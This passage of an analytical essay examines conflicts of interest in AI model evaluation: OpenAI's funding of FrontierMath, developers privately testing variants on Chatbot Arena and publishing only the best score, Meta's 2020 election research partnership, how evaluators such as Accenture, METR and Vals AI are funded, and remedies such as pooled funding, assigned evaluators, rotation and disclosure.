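The study does not show how often companies used these rights, and the trials are more than twenty years old. But it is a good reason not to rely on an AI evaluation's statement that the evaluator is independent. The researchers could find the discrepancies only because ethics committees had kept the protocols. AI evaluators have no such archive, but they could create one by depositing the publication clauses of each contract with a body such as the AI Evaluator Forum before they start work.

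### OpenAI and FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When OpenAI presented its o3 model in December 2024, the model scored just over 25%, while earlier models had scored less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). The public did not know until that day that OpenAI had funded the test.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the problems and solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was setting aside. Epoch could publish the results of any model it tested, but needed OpenAI's permission to reveal who had paid. Epoch asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, and received permission only shortly before the o3 presentation.

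The contract accounted for only part of the secrecy. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, replying to the critical online post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, wrote that his organisation had been "restricted from disclosing the partnership". Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that an AI company was sponsoring their work, and Epoch AI later acknowledged that it could have told them.

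None of this proves that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, but as a sponsor with the solutions, it had an opportunity to do so that its competitors lacked. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI had reported the score accurately, but The Decoder reported him saying that Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had tested o3 on the problems it was holding back.

Fifty problems provide only a rough check. If a model can really solve 25% of both sets, the standard error of the difference between its scores on the 50 reserved problems and the other 250 is

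√(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/50 + 1/250)) ≈ 0.067

Chance alone could therefore produce a gap of about 13 percentage points. A small advantage from having seen the solutions would go unnoticed.

Epoch apologised and promised to tell contributors and the public from the outset who its sponsors are and what data they can access. OpenAI had already commissioned even harder problems, so their commercial relationship continued publicly.

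### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks AI models by popular vote. Users enter a prompt, compare replies from two anonymous models and choose the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 model variants there in the run-up to releasing Llama 4. A developer could see how each variant scored and release only the one it preferred, while the other scores stayed private.

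This lets a developer benefit from luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model without telling Arena. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the scores were not evidence of a real difference. That is correct, but a developer who published only the higher score would still have gained 17 points by chance.

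The expected gain grows with the number of copies. If each score has a standard error of s, the highest score among 2 identical copies will on average be 0.56s above the true value. With 10 copies it will be 1.54s above, and with 27 about 2s. In the experiment, s was about 11 points, so the highest of 27 scores would on average have been more than 20 points above the true value.

Arena replies that the effect of luck disappears as new users vote. It estimates that 50 private tests followed by 3,000 votes would inflate a score by about 11 points, and that the effect would then shrink towards zero. This is a good answer for the long-term ranking, but a weaker one for launch day, when a high position attracts the most attention. The larger gains that Singh and colleagues report are less reliable. Their study gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points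 from 20 in another, and Arena points out that the size depends on how much variation they assumed.

The two sides also disagree about who could take part. The researchers say only a few preferred companies knew about private testing, while the leaderboard's operators say their published policy had made it open to everyone since March 2024. The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that the operators' first public reply did not address companies picking their best score.

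Arena's current policy, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several variants and receive the results privately. A privately tested model's score counts as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release. This corrects for luck but does not meet the researchers' main demand, which was that the leaderboard publish every score. Readers still cannot learn from the policy how many variants a developer rejected before releasing a ranked model.

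### The Meta election studies

In 2020, Facebook, now Meta, invited academics to study its effect on that year's US election. The terms were better than those of most industry research. Facebook (2020) announced that the researchers would record their hypotheses in advance and publish in open-access journals. It also invited Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, to observe the project and comment publicly. Meta said in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence" and that it had not paid them.

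Wagner spent more than 500 hours observing the Meta 2020 US election research partnership. He concluded that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy, but that the project should not be a model for others because it had "independence by permission" from Meta. He explained his reasoning to Hendrix (2023) in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money for themselves. They had the final say on methods and interpretation but never held the raw data on individual users. Meta could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds, and it would not let them invent new features to test. In one case, the academics asked for data on who followed whom and understood that Meta had refused. After a journal accepted their paper, a Meta researcher told them that a study with such data would have been possible. Wagner could not tell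 whether Meta had held something back or the two sides had misunderstood each other.

Meta also guided the order of the papers. The first four covered experiments that its own researchers had expected to show the smallest effects, and many news outlets ran headlines saying Facebook was not to blame for polarisation. These experiments were also the quickest to analyse, which may be why they came first. Either way, the public heard the news most favourable to Meta first, although it was accurate. Meta's policy chief, Nick Clegg, then made claims about the results that both the journal *Science* and Wagner thought went too far.

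Meta's greatest power was deciding whether there would be another study. A critical article in Tech Policy Press notes that no such partnership covered the 2024 election and that Meta had made its platforms harder for academics to study. Under the EU's rules for vetted researchers, a regulator decides whether a study goes ahead.

### Who funds assessors now

The table compares the main kinds of assessor by what they could lose if they published something a developer disliked.

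| Assessor | Main source of money | Other ties to developers | What a critical report could cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture | Anthropic pays for the evaluation | A joint business with Anthropic | The evaluation contract and business built on Claude |
| METR | Donations | Free use of models, access to unreleased ones, personal relationships | Access and credits |
| Vals AI and other commercial evaluators | Investors and customers | Developers may be customers | Sales |
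| Public institutes | Governments | Voluntary access agreements | Access, and perhaps political support |
| Independent researchers | Universities and grants | Sometimes company credits, grants or hopes of a job | Credits, an account or a job |

Accenture has the most obvious conflict of interest. Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture nine months before naming it as an embedded evaluator. The two planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude and sell a joint product to large companies. When NPR asked about the conflict, Accenture pointed to press releases that did not mention it. The arrangement would not meet the condition on other commercial ties in the evaluators' open letter.

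Evidence from credit ratings suggests that such ties matter. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Accenture could survive losing one evaluation contract, and a false assurance could damage its reputation with other clients, but its Claude business may be worth far more than the contract.

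Anthropic does not defend direct payment as a permanent solution. It said in its announcement that there was no settled way to fund independent evaluation, that the work was urgent, and that the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources", CNBC reported.

METR has disclosed that it has an incentive to stay on good terms with AI developers because they let it use their models for free and work with unreleased ones. It also shares a research centre with some AI company employees, and some people on the project had close personal relationships with company staff, according to NPR. METR has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy.

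METR could reduce one of these ties by paying for its own computing. By August 2026, it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, CNBC reports, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. The credits for the Hugging Face investigation were worth roughly $400,000, or about 0.6% of the $71 million. But METR would still depend on developers' goodwill for access to unreleased models, which donations can't buy.

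Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests models on tasks from particular industries, has grown from eight employees to about thirty this year and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Its investors will want it to keep growing. If developers become important customers, publishing a benchmark that makes their models look bad could cost the company revenue.

### The same standard for open researchers

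Independent researchers have conflicts of interest too. Those who rely on a company's free credits, or hope to work there, have a reason to soften their criticism. Others have a reason to emphasize alarming results, which attract more attention than reassuring ones and may bring in grants. Nonprofits whose donors worry about AI can have the same incentive.

The leaderboard study itself had a conflict of interest. Eight of its thirteen authors worked at Cohere or its research lab, and Cohere's models compete on the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues disclosed this and said they began investigating after noticing that users saw one of Cohere's models less often than rival models.

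Because the study was published openly, Arena could respond to it. Arena complained that the study gave open models only 8.8% of the activity, whereas its own statistics gave them 40.9%. The study's published version lists fully open-source models (8.9%) separately from those with only open weights (29.7%). Together they make up 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

However, checking the numbers does not correct for bias in the choice of question. Researchers at Cohere had an obvious reason to investigate a rule that seemed to hurt Cohere, and less reason to look for one that helped it. It matters who had a motive to look for a flaw, as well as whether the flaw is real.

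### Possible remedies

Developers could pay into a common fund, which would then pay the evaluators. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderate-assurance audit costs $1 million or more, so annual audits of five developers would need at least $5 million. But contributors to a voluntary fund could leave after a critical report. To prevent this, a law could make the payments compulsory, or developers could commit the money several years in advance. Even then, a developer could limit the evaluators' access.

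A third party could assign the evaluators. This would stop developers from choosing a lenient one, but it might give them an evaluator with weak security or the wrong skills. The assigning body could choose only from evaluators qualified in the subject and let the developer object on listed grounds, such as a conflict with a competitor. It should publish the number of objections, because a developer that rejected enough candidates would in effect be choosing its evaluator. The assigning body would also need funding that the developers did not control. A register of auditors, such as the one California has created, could supply names but would leave the choice with the developer.

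Rotation is a weaker remedy on its own. Gujarat's old rules barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, but false reports were still common because the plant chose the next auditor. Rotation helps more if the evaluator has a fixed term that the developer can neither shorten nor renew, because the evaluator then gains nothing from a friendly report. The usual objection is that each new team has to learn how the company works. Replacing half of the team at a time would preserve some of that knowledge. Three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported compulsory rotation of accounting firms in testimony on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, but the proposal did not become law.

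Disclosure is the cheapest remedy and the easiest to start now, but readers rarely know how much to discount a report because of what is disclosed. METR's statement about its incentives is candid, but readers can't tell from it which sentences would have been harsher without them. Numbers would help, so assessors could state what share of their income came from each developer, the value of any free credits, and any job offers their staff received during the work. Independent researchers should disclose the same information. Judging by the clinical trials, someone should also check these disclosures against the contracts.

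Random re-checks can catch errors whatever their cause, so they would be useful even if the funding stayed as it is. Developers may object that each re-check exposes their secrets to another organisation. To repeat tests of a model's behaviour, the second team would need only the same restricted account as the first. But re-checking a study of internal records would mean showing that team the confidential evidence itself, and developers who are reluctant to admit even one team are unlikely to volunteer for this.
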